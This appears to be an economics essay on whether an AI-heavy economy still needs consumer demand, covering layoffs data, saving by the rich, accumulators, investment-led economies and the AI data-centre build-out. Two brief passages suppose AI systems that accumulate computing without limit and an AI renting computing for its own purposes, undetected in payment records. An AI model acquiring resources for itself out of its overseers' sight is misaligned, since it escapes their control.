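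Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that demand could come from wealth instead of wages. When prices fall, people's money and other assets can buy more, so they may spend more (the Pigou effect). It also argues that central banks could still raise spending, and that a liquidity trap would require miserable conditions for both investment and consumption. The argument is reasonable for total demand, but the Pigou effect doesn't help people who have no assets.

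In the most detailed rebuttal, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) points out that income from capital also gets spent or invested, if more slowly than wages. It adds that replacing office workers would take far more computing than AI uses today. If everyone wants that computing at once, its price will rise, and firms will keep people for any task where AI costs more. This would slow layoffs, but it would protect wages only until suppliers build enough data centres or AI needs less computing per task.

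Citadel Securities also argues that output can't boom while demand collapses, because the national accounts have to balance. The argument is correct, but a rise in investment alone could balance the accounts, and in Citrini's scenario output starts shrinking in 2027.

Citadel Securities sets stricter conditions for a lasting slump than necessary. It says AI would have to spread much faster, replace nearly all labour and face no shortage of computing, with hardly any new investment and no response from governments. Fornaro and Wolf's model produces a slump when capital's share of income rises by three percentage points and the central bank fails to react.

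Krugman makes an exception too, saying that AI could cause a recession if the people who lose from it have a lot of debt and have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence for this. Citrini's mortgage story describes this case, so it is probably the strongest part of the scenario, although it requires many well-paid people to lose their incomes first.

Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks AI probably won't crash the economy, and that governments know what to do if it does. He may be right, but in that case governments, not firms, would be preserving customers' incomes.

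### Jobs and spending in 2026

Citrini's recession starts in 2027, so the data can't test it yet, but they can test the wave of layoffs that opens the scenario in early 2026. When the memo came out, US unemployment was 4.28% and job postings for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, according to Citadel Securities. The share of adults who used AI at work every day was roughly stable. By August adoption had grown, but not explosively. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

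Young workers are the main exception. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a Stanford finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers since late 2022. The investment firm a16z replied that entry-level jobs had increased where AI helps workers instead of replacing them. The Stanford group's update, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Ruyu Chen (August 2026), puts young workers' employment in these occupations 19% below that of their peers. Its title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, is a fair summary of the jobs data so far.

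Low hiring of young people might also be an early stage of displacement. Xupeng Chen notes that firms can reduce their wage bill by laying people off, paying them less, or not hiring. He expects the hiring freeze to come first and to be the hardest to see, because leaving a job unfilled doesn't lead to a claim for unemployment benefits. The Stanford figures are consistent with this, but also with a freeze that stays confined to a few occupations.

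Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using profits to test for their trap. Cheaper technology normally raises profits, so mass layoffs together with falling profits would be hard to explain without something like it. They expect to see this first in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, and say displacement isn't yet large enough to reveal it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, cites Bank of America analysts who found in February that recent productivity gains had gone mostly to profits, while labour income was falling as a share of US GDP. He also reports a comparison with the "Engels' pause" in industrialising Britain, when output per person grew and wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. If he is right, the shift away from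 wages is much older than modern AI, and workers' share can shrink for decades without a collapse in sales.

Consumer spending may also depend less on wages than Citrini assumes. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, says the wealth people have gained from rising share prices has supported spending more than AI investment has, but he considers this support fragile. If he is right, a fall in share prices could cut spending before AI has replaced many workers, with no earlier sign in the jobs figures.

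None of this evidence shows firms protecting their customers' incomes, and neither side of the dispute gives them a reason to. If Krugman is right, layoffs in one industry don't reduce total sales, so firms have nothing to protect. If Falk and Tsoukalas are right, layoffs do reduce sales, and each firm makes them anyway. The need for customers could still lead firms to lobby for an automation tax, since all seven would earn more under one if the government returned the revenue to them in equal amounts. But a firm that left the lobbying to the other six would gain just as much from the tax.

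## Owners who want wealth more than goods

If workers lose their wages and firms do nothing to replace that income, sales depend on what owners buy. The owners on Imas's island have no use for an eleventh coconut, though one of them might still want a second harvester simply to own more. Luxemburg thought only fanatics would expand production for its own sake, but some economists think many rich people similarly save for the sake of having wealth.

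### A taste for wealth

In a model from Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, a person divides his resources between consumption, $c$, and wealth that he keeps, $w$. Both give him satisfaction, or utility:

$$u(c) + v(w)$$

An owner puts each dollar into consumption or wealth, whichever adds more utility. Once an owner on the island has all the fish and coconuts he wants, he saves all further income if another dollar of wealth adds any utility. Carroll points out that a modest liking for wealth is enough, if it fades more slowly than the appetite for consumption.

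The appetite for consumption doesn't have to disappear completely either. In Carroll's worked example, one more unit of consumption is worth $1/c^2$ and one more unit of wealth is worth $1/(w+1)$. The two are equal when $c^2 = w+1$, which gives these choices:

| Resources | Consumed | Kept as wealth | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |
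| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

The person in the first row looks like an ordinary consumer who spends everything. The person in the last row has the same tastes but consumes only about half a cent of an extra dollar.

Carroll argues that people who love money, status or power, or who hope to endow a foundation, all save as if they valued wealth itself. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". These motives can affect production differently, even if they may be interchangeable in a model of saving. Someone who wants power has to keep control of companies, while someone who is keeping score may be just as happy if his land doubles in price.

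### What the savings buy

Suppose an owner saves \$100. What firms can sell as a result depends on the form in which he holds it:

| What the owner does with the \$100 | What firms can sell because of it |
|---|---|
| Orders a machine | A machine |
| Lends it to a household or government that spends it | Whatever the borrower buys |
| Buys existing land or shares | Nothing, unless the seller spends the money |
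| Keeps it as cash | Nothing |

Owners who want machines are the buyers that Tugan-Baranovsky's economy needs, but owners who want cash or land may cause a slump. Firms can build more machines to meet higher demand, whereas higher demand for land mostly raises its price. The higher price may even satisfy the owners, because it makes them wealthier on paper although nobody has produced anything.

The savings of rich Americans have largely gone to borrowers. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, estimate that the richest 1% saved more each year after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s, by about 3% of national income. Since 2000, their saving has on average exceeded all net investment in the country. Net investment did not rise. Instead, the government ran bigger deficits, and the bottom 90% of households saved less and borrowed more.

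Mian and colleagues traced the money through banks, funds and companies to see who had ultimately lent it. Claims on household and government debt made up almost two thirds of the increase in the top 1%'s financial assets. In the latest revision, Mian and colleagues say these savings financed much of the rise in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and the growth of federal debt afterward.

So some of the owners' savings ended up paying for other people's consumption. This depends on borrowers being able to repay. A bank lends to a baker because it expects him to repay out of his earnings, and it would presumably stop if he had none. Governments could still borrow. In *The Debt-Inequality Cycle*, Mian (2026) argues that when persistent saving by high-income households weakens demand, governments have to keep borrowing, even in good years.

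Government borrowing may also have caused some of the saving by the rich. *Fiscal Policy and the Saving Glut of the Rich* attributes part of it to the US government's switch in the early 1980s from inflation to debt as a way to pay for redistribution. With progressive taxes, this switch leads top earners to accumulate the debt as an asset. On either explanation, rich Americans became much wealthier without causing an investment boom.

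### Do the rich save a larger share?

Whether the rich save a larger share of their income than other households depends on whether rising asset prices count as saving. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2021) uses Norwegian tax records covering the whole population from 2005 to 2015. When capital gains are excluded, a typical household with positive wealth saved about 7% of its income, and the richest households saved no larger a share than the others. When capital gains are included, the top 1% saved about 50%.

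They illustrate the difference with two people who each earn \$100,000 and save \$10,000 of it. One owns nothing else, and the other owns assets worth \$1 million that rise in price by 2%. If that gain counts as income, the second person saves \$30,000 out of \$120,000, a saving rate of 25% instead of 10%, though both set aside the same amount from their earnings.

Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding", and they can explain it without assuming that owners want wealth for its own sake. If share prices rise while dividends stay the same, an owner who sells some shares to consume more will receive less in dividends later, so she has little reason to sell. Saving by holding creates no orders for machine makers, so a high saving rate that comes from holding isn't evidence that owners will sustain production.

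American data suggest that the rich do save more. In 2022, the bottom half of Americans consumed more than their income, while the top 1% consumed only about a sixth of theirs, according to Gindelsky and Martin (2025), in *The Polarization of Personal Saving*. A single year can mislead, though, because some people are in the top 1% only in an unusually good year. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, avoid this by dividing the wealth of households aged 48 to 62, including pensions and Social Security, by their estimated lifetime earnings:

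| Group by lifetime earnings | Wealth divided by lifetime earnings | Same, without unrealised capital gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 60% | about 0.25 | about 0.20 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Top 2% | 1.01 | 0.71 |

Capital gains explain part of the gap, but it remains large without them. Llanes and colleagues think the Norwegian result differs partly because Fagereng and his co-authors ranked households by wealth. The wealthiest households include retired people and young heirs, who tend to save less than people still building a fortune.

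### Firms and endowments

Part of the disagreement about saving probably comes from how companies' retained profits are counted. When a firm earns \$10 million and pays no dividend, its shares should rise in value by roughly \$10 million. The national accounts record the retained profit as saving by the firm, but a household survey is likely to show the rise in share value as a capital gain.

This might help explain why estimates for the richest tenth of Americans are so far apart. *The Anatomy of the Global Saving Glut* (Bauluz, Novokmet and Schularick, 2023) attributes 72% of the growth in their wealth between 1980 and 2018 to saving and 28% to capital gains. *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2026) uses a household survey and finds that capital gains make up over 80% of their total saving. It also finds that the usual method,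 which follows wealth groups instead of the same households over time, exaggerates how much saving rates differ between rich and poor. Mian and his co-authors used a method of this kind but found a similar rise in saving when they subtracted consumption from income.

Bauluz and colleagues assume that 95 cents of each dollar a firm retains adds to saving, compared with 50 cents of each dollar it pays out. If that is about right, a company that stops paying dividends cuts its shareholders' consumption even if none of them wants wealth for its own sake. They could sell some shares to replace the lost dividends, but most apparently don't. The company may not build anything with the money either. Since the mid-1990s, American firms outside finance have put much more into bank deposits and money market funds, and Mian and his co-authors count this as one way shareholders lend to households and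 the government.

An endowment can also outlive everyone who cared about it. If a university's endowment earns 8% a year and the university spends 5% of it, the fund grows by 3% a year indefinitely. Its spending on teaching grows too, so an economist might say that the fund has only postponed its spending on people.

### Consumption put off until later

The same objection applies to all wealth. Owners who build machines today can use them to make bread later, so an economy with high saving may serve people as well as any other, just later.

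Carroll tested whether this describes the richest Americans. If they were saving for their own old age, they would run down their wealth late in life or buy annuities, which pay an income until death. Households over 65 held an average of 55% of their wealth in annuities and similar assets, including their homes. The richest 1% held only 10% of theirs this way, and their wealth did not noticeably fall as they aged.

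If rich people were saving for their children, those without children should be more willing to spend down their wealth. But essentially none of the wealthy, childless elderly people in Carroll's surveys reported spending more than their income. Only 2% of the richest households called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save. However, the surveys included very few childless households, and people don't always report their motives reliably. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2000) also finds that people with high lifetime incomes save more, but concludes that caution and bequests explain it. So it isn't settled how many rich people want wealth for itself.

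Suppose, though, that the objection is right, and an owner has \$100 that earns 5% a year. If he consumes 1% of the fund every year, the fund and his consumption both grow by 4% a year. Discounted at 5%, his future consumption is worth exactly \$100 today:

$$\frac{1}{0.05 - 0.04} = 100$$

In this sense the whole fund is postponed consumption. But the owner consumes only a fifth of his income each year and reinvests the rest, and half of the fund's \$100 value comes from consumption more than 72 years away.

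If an owner with \$100 of wealth is satiated and consumes \$1 a year forever, his future consumption, discounted at 5%, is worth only $1/0.05$, or \$20. The other \$80 never pays for anything a person uses.

The objection holds only for the first owner, although both owners consume \$1 this year. Even when it holds, it doesn't imply any minimum on what an economy produces for people in a given year. It also concerns the owner's consumption, none of which goes to someone who has lost his wages, now or later.

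### A few accumulators might be enough

In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel argues that whoever accumulates the most will eventually decide what the economy makes. Evolution gave humans wants that helped them survive and reproduce. He expects a similar process to favour AI systems, and firms that use them, if they keep growing and always seek more of some resource, such as computing power.

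Some owners may already want wealth more than goods. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits and spend them on himself, but prefers to have it build more data centres. Trammell adds that rational people who never tire of what capital can provide will save more than those who do, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth and their wants will determine most spending.

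How long this takes depends heavily on the return on capital. Suppose accumulators start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest all their income, while everyone else consumes 60% of theirs. At a return of 5% a year, the accumulators own half of all wealth after about 160 years. At 30%, which Patel uses as an example, it takes about 31 years.

Imas objected that tycoons have usually wanted admiration, and many have ended up building libraries. He doubted that many people want only to accumulate wealth, but conceded that he had no answer if a few such people were enough. Trammell replied that such people have always existed but have not taken over the economy because of what he called dissipation shocks. They died, and their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

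With the same numbers, an accumulator's fortune grows about three times as much as other people's over 40 years at a 5% return, so an heir who loses 70% of it undoes the whole advantage. At a 30% return, it grows nearly 400 times as much, and the heir would have to lose more than 99% of it. An AI-run firm, a well-designed trust or a person who could live indefinitely might have no heir to lose it.

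This arithmetic assumes equal returns, no taxes and secure property for decades. Imas pointed out that returns could also fall as capital accumulates. Patel answered that if somebody always wants more robots, his own demand will keep up their value, and Trammell agreed. But the selection argument also predicts that the richest households will save an unusually large share of their income, and the Norwegian data give this little support so far, because those households did not do so when capital gains are excluded.

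Trammell also mentioned reasons to accumulate wealth other than loving it for its own sake. People who compete for political or religious influence may always want more money than their rivals have. A utilitarian philanthropist might want to fill other star systems with happy beings, and would be unlikely to run out of uses for money. Some of that spending would benefit someone, though perhaps no one who is human or alive today.

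Patel thinks it makes little difference what an accumulator wants to accumulate. His extreme case is a von Neumann probe, a machine that travels to other solar systems and uses what it finds there to build copies of itself. It could use the resources of every solar system it reached, but it would not need goods such as bread. Trammell pointed out that the probes might not appear in GDP unless the law recognised them as persons who own themselves. He thought labour's share of income, as we usually count it, could remain high in such a world.

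## Economies that grew while households bought little

Several economies have grown quickly while households bought half of output or less, though none has yet run without consumers. Governments bought most of the rest in some of these economies, and investors who expected later sales did so in others.

American households are still their country's main buyers. They spent \$22.3 trillion a year on consumption in the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database of official statistics. The Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) puts GDP at \$33.0 trillion, so households bought 67.6% of it. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* gives the government's share. China's official figures for 2024 are very different:

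| | Household consumption | Government | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67.6% (third quarter of 2026) | 17.5% (third quarter of 2026) | 17.7% (2025) |
| China, 2024 | about 40% | about 17% | about 40% |

The two government figures aren't quite comparable, because the American one includes public investment such as roads, which China counts under investment. Net exports make up the rest, and they are negative for the United States.

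A high household share of GDP isn't a sign of a healthy economy. According to FRED, the American share rose from 74% in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, during the Great Depression. Households were buying less, but private investment had fallen much further, from 16.4% of GDP to 3.1%.

### The American war economy

Household consumption fell from 69.3% of American GDP in 1940 to 48.4% in 1944. Private investment also fell, from 15% of GDP in 1941 to 7.1% in 1942, according to FRED. Government purchases and net exports made up the remaining 39% or so in 1942, as the government bought ships, aircraft and ammunition.

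By official estimates, US output grew by about three quarters between 1940 and 1944, after inflation, while household consumption grew by about a tenth. The economic historian Robert Higgs disputes these estimates. He argues that price controls hid shortages and falling quality, and that the price of a tank is a poor measure of its worth when the government is the only buyer. People may well have been worse off than the estimates suggest, but the factories were certainly running, and unemployment was close to 1% by 1944.

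A government can replace household orders with its own on a very large scale, at least for four years. The US government did this in the Second World War with human workers, most of whom shared its purpose. They also earned more than they could spend, because there were few cars or refrigerators to buy, and they saved more than a fifth of their after-tax income. By 1946, household consumption was back to 63.4% of GDP.

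### Feldman's machines

In 1928, Grigory Feldman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, modeled what would happen if planners used most new machines to make more machines. Evsey Domar, an American growth theorist, introduced the model to English-speaking readers in 1957.

Feldman divided production roughly as Marx did, into a department that makes machines and one that makes consumer goods. A machine can't change departments once it is installed, since a loom can't roll steel. The planners' main decision is $\gamma$, the share of new machines that they send to the machine-making department. If $v$ is the number of machines it takes to produce one more unit of output a year, and machines never wear out, the output of machines ($I$) and of consumer goods ($C$) develops like this:

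$$I_{t+1} = I_t\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{v}\right) \qquad\qquad C_{t+1} = C_t + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,I_t}{v}$$

Machine output grows at a constant rate, $\gamma/v$. Consumer goods grow by whatever the remaining machines can add. Suppose a country starts with 10 units of machines and 90 of consumer goods a year, and $v$ is 4:

| Share of new machines used to make machines | Consumer goods after 10 years | Consumer goods after 20 years | Machine output after 20 years |
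|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 115 | 156 | 27 |
| 80% | 103 | 183 | 383 |
| 100% | 90 | 90 | 867 |

Under the 80% plan, people get less for sixteen years and more after that. This was the argument for putting heavy industry first, in which machines count as postponed consumption, like savings.

The last row is close to Tugan-Baranovsky's economy. Consumption never changes, and machine output grows by 25% a year for as long as the planners continue. Luxemburg asked what would make owners invest in such an economy. Here nobody has to expect a profit or find a customer, because the planners decide where the steelworks sends its steel. But nothing in the model makes the planners switch to consumer goods in year 17.

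### What happened to Soviet consumption

The first Soviet Five-Year Plan began in 1928 and gave priority to steel, coal and machinery. The government forced peasants into collective farms and bought their grain at very low prices. It then added a heavy tax to the price of bread and other consumer goods. This turnover tax became its largest source of revenue, so people who bought bread were paying for steelworks that the state had chosen to build. In 1932 and 1933, a famine killed several million people while the state continued to collect grain and export some of it.

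Abram Bergson, an American economist who reconstructed the Soviet accounts, estimated that household consumption fell from about 80% of output in 1928 to a little over half in 1937, while consumption per person hardly changed. Robert Allen recalculated consumption per person in *Farm to Factory* (2003) and found a rise of roughly a fifth by the late 1930s, much of it from peasants moving to better-paid work in cities. The estimates differ partly because prices are hard to compare when shops ration goods. On either estimate, output grew far faster than household consumption.

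Allen also thinks the priority for producer goods sped up growth, much as Feldman's model predicts, and that by the late 1930s it had begun to raise consumption too. It is harder to say whether Soviet citizens ever got all the consumption the model predicted. Living standards rose a lot after the 1940s, but planners kept favouring heavy industry and weapons.

Soviet growth slowed badly in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer attribute this mainly to the difficulty of replacing workers with machines, not to a shortage of customers. The country kept adding machines but was running out of additional workers to operate them, so each new machine added less output. If they are right, AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove the limit that slowed Soviet growth.

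### China's investment boom

In China, household consumption's share of GDP fell from about 47% in 2000 to about 35% in 2010, while investment's share rose to nearly half. Household consumption still roughly doubled over the decade because output grew about 2.7-fold.

Several kinds of buyer placed the orders for this investment. Local governments built roads, railways and industrial parks, often through companies they set up to borrow on their behalf. State-owned firms expanded with loans from state-owned banks, which for many years paid savers very little interest. Private manufacturers built factories, many of them to supply foreign customers.

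Property developers placed a large part of the orders. A new flat counts as investment in the national accounts even if the family who paid for it moves straight in. Some of China's investment was therefore household spending on things people use, and households were buying more than the low consumption share implies. But many families bought flats as savings and left them empty, which is closer to the taste for wealth that Carroll describes.

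A rough way to measure the return on all this is to divide investment's share of GDP by the growth rate:

$$\frac{I/Y}{\Delta Y/Y} = \frac{I}{\Delta Y}$$

Dividing investment's share of GDP by the growth rate gives the amount invested for each additional unit of yearly output. In 2007, China invested about 41% of GDP and grew by about 14%, so it took about 3 yuan of investment to add 1 yuan of yearly output. China Daily's *China's GDP surpasses 140t yuan for the first time* (2026) reports that GDP grew by 5% in 2025, to 140.19 trillion yuan. If investment was still about 40% of GDP, China invested around 56 trillion yuan to add about 7 trillion yuan of yearly output, or about 8 yuan for each yuan added.

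The ratio is crude because it attributes all growth to investment, although growth also depends on technology and the number of workers. It can also understate the value of projects such as railways, which may take decades to pay off. In *The Return to Capital in China* (2006), Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian measured profits instead, and found a return of about 20% a year and no clear sign that China was investing too much. Bai's later work found that the return fell sharply after 2008, when the government responded to the financial crisis with a huge building programme. The property developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021, and a long slump in housing followed.

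Investment no longer leads China's growth. The *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, from the National Bureau of Statistics, attributes only 0.8 percentage points of the 5% growth in 2025 to investment. Household and government consumption together added 2.6 points, and net exports added 1.6, nearly a third of the total. Luxemburg's objection to relying on foreign customers applies here, since countries can't all run trade surpluses at once.

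China's experience shows that investment can lead growth for well over a decade if the state directs credit and absorbs losses. Mises's claim that a business can't keep spending money it doesn't recover from consumers is probably true of a private bakery, but a Chinese local government can borrow again or get help from Beijing. The boom also employed hundreds of millions of people, whose wages and savings helped pay for it.

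### The AI build-out

In the United States, private firms are now investing heavily ahead of their sales. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had combined plans for \$725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That equals about 2.2% of American GDP, though the companies spend part of it abroad. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon alone would spend about \$220 billion, more than it had planned in the spring.

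*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Those numbers come from the first official estimate, which put GDP growth at 3.4%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that growth figure to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first thought.

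Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and GDP counts only domestic production. If a company spends \$100 on an American data centre, including \$60 on imported chips, investment rises by \$100, net exports fall by \$60, and American GDP rises by \$40. The other \$60 is production in Taiwan or South Korea.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth therefore depend on whether one subtracts the imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. He did not subtract imports, and he warned that the economy might have grown in other ways without the boom. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, allowed for imports and said in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to American growth in 2025.

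The official figures for the following year point the same way as Hatzius. The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, at annual rates and before adjusting for inflation. The investment figure comes from FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment*, and the last row is what remains:

| | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| GDP | +\$1,830 billion |
| Household consumption | +\$1,285 billion |
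| Private investment | about +\$650 billion |
| Government purchases | about +\$380 billion |
| Net exports | about −\$490 billion |

A worsening trade balance offset about three quarters of the rise in investment. Chips were only part of the reason, since oil prices and exports also changed. Household consumption accounted for 70% of the growth in GDP, and its share of GDP rose slightly, from 67.4% to 67.6%. So far, the American boom has added to household buying rather than replacing it.

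Single quarters can look quite different. In the first quarter of 2026, investment contributed 1.35 percentage points of the 2.1% growth and consumer spending only 0.37, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026). An economy can evidently grow for a quarter with very little contribution from consumers, but this is weak evidence that it could do so for ten years.

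Data centres also appear to be taking resources from things people use. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres, although high mortgage rates probably mattered too. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that some builders can't find construction workers, and that computer prices, which had been falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. It also finds that total wages grew by only 0.6% over the year after inflation, too little to explain the growth in consumption, and suggests that richer households are spending their stock market gains. If so, part of today's household demand depends, like the data centres, on optimism about AI.

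### Who pays for the data centres

Most of the money for the build-out comes from businesses that sell to people, directly or indirectly. Amazon sells to shoppers, and advertisers pay Google and Meta because people buy what they see advertised. But the build-out has outgrown these businesses' profits, and Business Standard's *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* reports that technology firms borrowed huge sums for it over the past year.

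Some suppliers also finance their own customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to \$10 billion in Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to \$5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying \$30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run it on Nvidia's chips. Part of the investors' money would therefore come back to them as sales.

Critics call such deals circular. Companies really do make the chips and pour the concrete, but the sales are weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because the seller supplied some of the money. In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers similarly lent to start-ups that bought their equipment, and they lost a lot of money when the start-ups failed. An investor can fund a customer's order today, but whether he can afford to fund another in a few years depends on what that customer's own customers pay.

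Those customers include both households and firms. In 2025, consumers provided about 70% of the revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's. Both companies have since grown a great deal. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than \$40 billion (The Business Times, August 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US\$40 billion ahead of IPO*) and Anthropic's was reportedly more than \$65 billion (Reuters, August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops \$65 billion, source says*). If the 2025 proportions still held, households would be paying the two companies about \$41 billion a year and firms about \$64 billion. The proportions have probably shifted towards firms, so the \$41 billion may overstate what households pay.

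Either way, households' direct payments for AI are small next to \$725 billion of investment. But firms' payments for AI don't show that demand is independent of people. When a bank pays for an AI system that answers customers' questions, that is intermediate demand, like the bakery's flour, and the bank expects to recover the cost from its customers. The investors are betting on many more such uses. This supports a weak form of the necessity claim, in which somebody has to expect buyers eventually, but those buyers could be firms that are building something.

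### What software agents pay each other

AI systems can also buy from each other without a person approving each payment, for example through x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025. A program that requests data from a website receives a price, pays it in tokens tied to the dollar, and gets the data without anyone having to open an account or type in a card number.

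The number of x402 payments soared in October 2025, largely because people were using the system to buy PING, a speculative token. In March 2026, the news site CoinDesk reported an estimate from the analytics firm Artemis that x402 handled about \$28,000 a day. American households spend about two million times that amount on consumption every day. Artemis also thought around half of the x402 transactions were artificial, such as payments people made to themselves. The volume may have grown since, and x402 is only one of several systems, but these payments would have to grow enormously before they mattered to an economy.

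They also belong in different places in the national accounts:

| Payment | How it counts |
|---|---|
| A firm's agent pays for data or computing that the firm uses up | Intermediate demand |
| A firm's agent orders a machine | Final demand (investment) |
| A person's agent buys a film or a meal | Final demand (household consumption) |
| Someone buys a speculative token from its previous owner | Neither, apart from any fee |
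| A developer sends money between his own accounts as a test | Neither, apart from any fee |

Most of the uses that x402's designers describe, such as paying for data and computing, belong in the first row. An AI system that rented computing for its own purposes would also be hard to detect here, because the public record of a token payment shows the amount and the two accounts, but usually not who owns the money or why they spent it.

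## Whose wants count when income is concentrated

Suppose an audit traced every payment in an economy, including payments made by software, to money owned by some human. Human spending would then direct all production, but that spending might come from very few people.

About two hundred years ago, Sismondi imagined an economy with only one person to mock a passage in Ricardo's *Principles*. Ricardo had written that a man who earns £2,000 a year on his capital doesn't care whether it employs a hundred workers or a thousand. Similarly, he thought it made no difference whether a nation had ten million inhabitants or twelve, if its rent and profits stayed the same. Sismondi replied that the only thing left to wish for, then, was that the king should live alone on the island and "by continuously turning a crank cause automatons to do all the work of England". Marx copied out both passages in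 1844.

When Say made a similar complaint, Ricardo answered that he had never dismissed anyone's happiness and had only disputed Adam Smith's view that a country with a larger workforce can afford larger fleets and armies.

The king's island has no shortage of demand as long as the king keeps wanting things. It also fits the direction claim, since human wants determine everything the automatons make. If ten million people returned to the island with no property and no work that the automatons couldn't do, production wouldn't have to change. The economy could still be accurately described as serving human wants, even though it ignored the wants of everyone except the king.

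Halévy (1933), in *Sismondi*, reprints one of Sismondi's more realistic examples. A landowner receives 100 écus a year for a plot that yields produce worth 1,000. He finds he can get 110 by letting it run wild and renting it out as pasture. He dismisses his gardener and gains 10 écus, while the nation loses 890.

The other is a farm where ten workers grow 120 sacks of wheat. Each worker earns ten sacks, eats three and trades seven for other necessities. The owner uses ten sacks in the same way and trades his remaining ten for luxuries. Then a new machine raises each worker's output from 12 sacks to 18, and the owner finds that seven workers are enough. If the wage stays at ten sacks, the harvest divides like this:

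| | Ten workers | Seven workers and the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 120 | 126 |
| Sacks that pay for necessities | 110 | 80 |
| Sacks that pay for luxuries | 10 | 46 |

Sismondi used the farm to argue that producers may fail to find buyers. Even if everything sells, wheat that used to feed the makers of cheap cloth and pots now feeds the makers of lace and carriages. The harvest is larger than before, but the three workers who lost their jobs have no claim on it.

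### How a market weighs wants

Eflornithine can save people in the late stage of sleeping sickness, a disease spread by tsetse flies in Africa. Its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients were too poor to be a profitable market. In 2000, American regulators approved an eflornithine cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair, and this version had paying customers. The sleeping-sickness patients presumably wanted the drug more, but their want, like the unemployed spinner's hunger, was not effective demand.

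In 1960, the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi found an exact way to describe how markets weigh people's wants. He proved that a competitive market produces the same result as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

$$\alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the planner gives it. To see where the weights come from, let $\lambda_i$ be the utility that person $i$ would get from one more dollar. People buy bread until another loaf adds just as much utility as its price would add if they spent it on something else. So for every person and every good $j$ that they buy,

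$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\cdot(\text{utility of one more unit of good } j) = \text{price of good } j$$

Let $\lambda_i$ be how much an extra dollar means to person $i$. Everyone pays the same price, so if the planner sets each person's weight to $1/\lambda_i$, the last loaf adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever eats it, and moving loaves between people can't raise the sum. An extra dollar means less to a rich person, so a rich person's $\lambda_i$ is small and their weight is large.

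For example, an owner with an income of 95 and a worker with an income of 5 have identical tastes. If the value of an extra dollar to each person is 1 divided by their income, the weights are 95 and 5, so the owner gets 95% of every good. A planner who gave them equal weights would split every good in half.

The weights depend on the scale we choose for utility, so they shouldn't be taken as a measure of anyone's importance in the market. If an extra dollar were worth 1 divided by income squared, the owner's weight would be 361 times the worker's instead of 19 times, but the owner would still get 95% of the bread. The weights also depend on initial ownership, which Negishi's theorem takes as given. The theorem also assumes that people always want more of something. The owners on Imas's island get nothing from an extra dollar, so $\lambda_i$ is zero and they have no finite weight.

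Some climate models use these weights on purpose. Elizabeth Stanton explains in *Negishi Welfare Weights in Integrated Assessment Models* (2011) that with equal weights, the optimal policy in these models would move a lot of income from rich regions to poor ones. The models' designers wanted advice about emissions, so they chose weights that make the existing distribution of income look optimal.

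### A tenfold boom with less food

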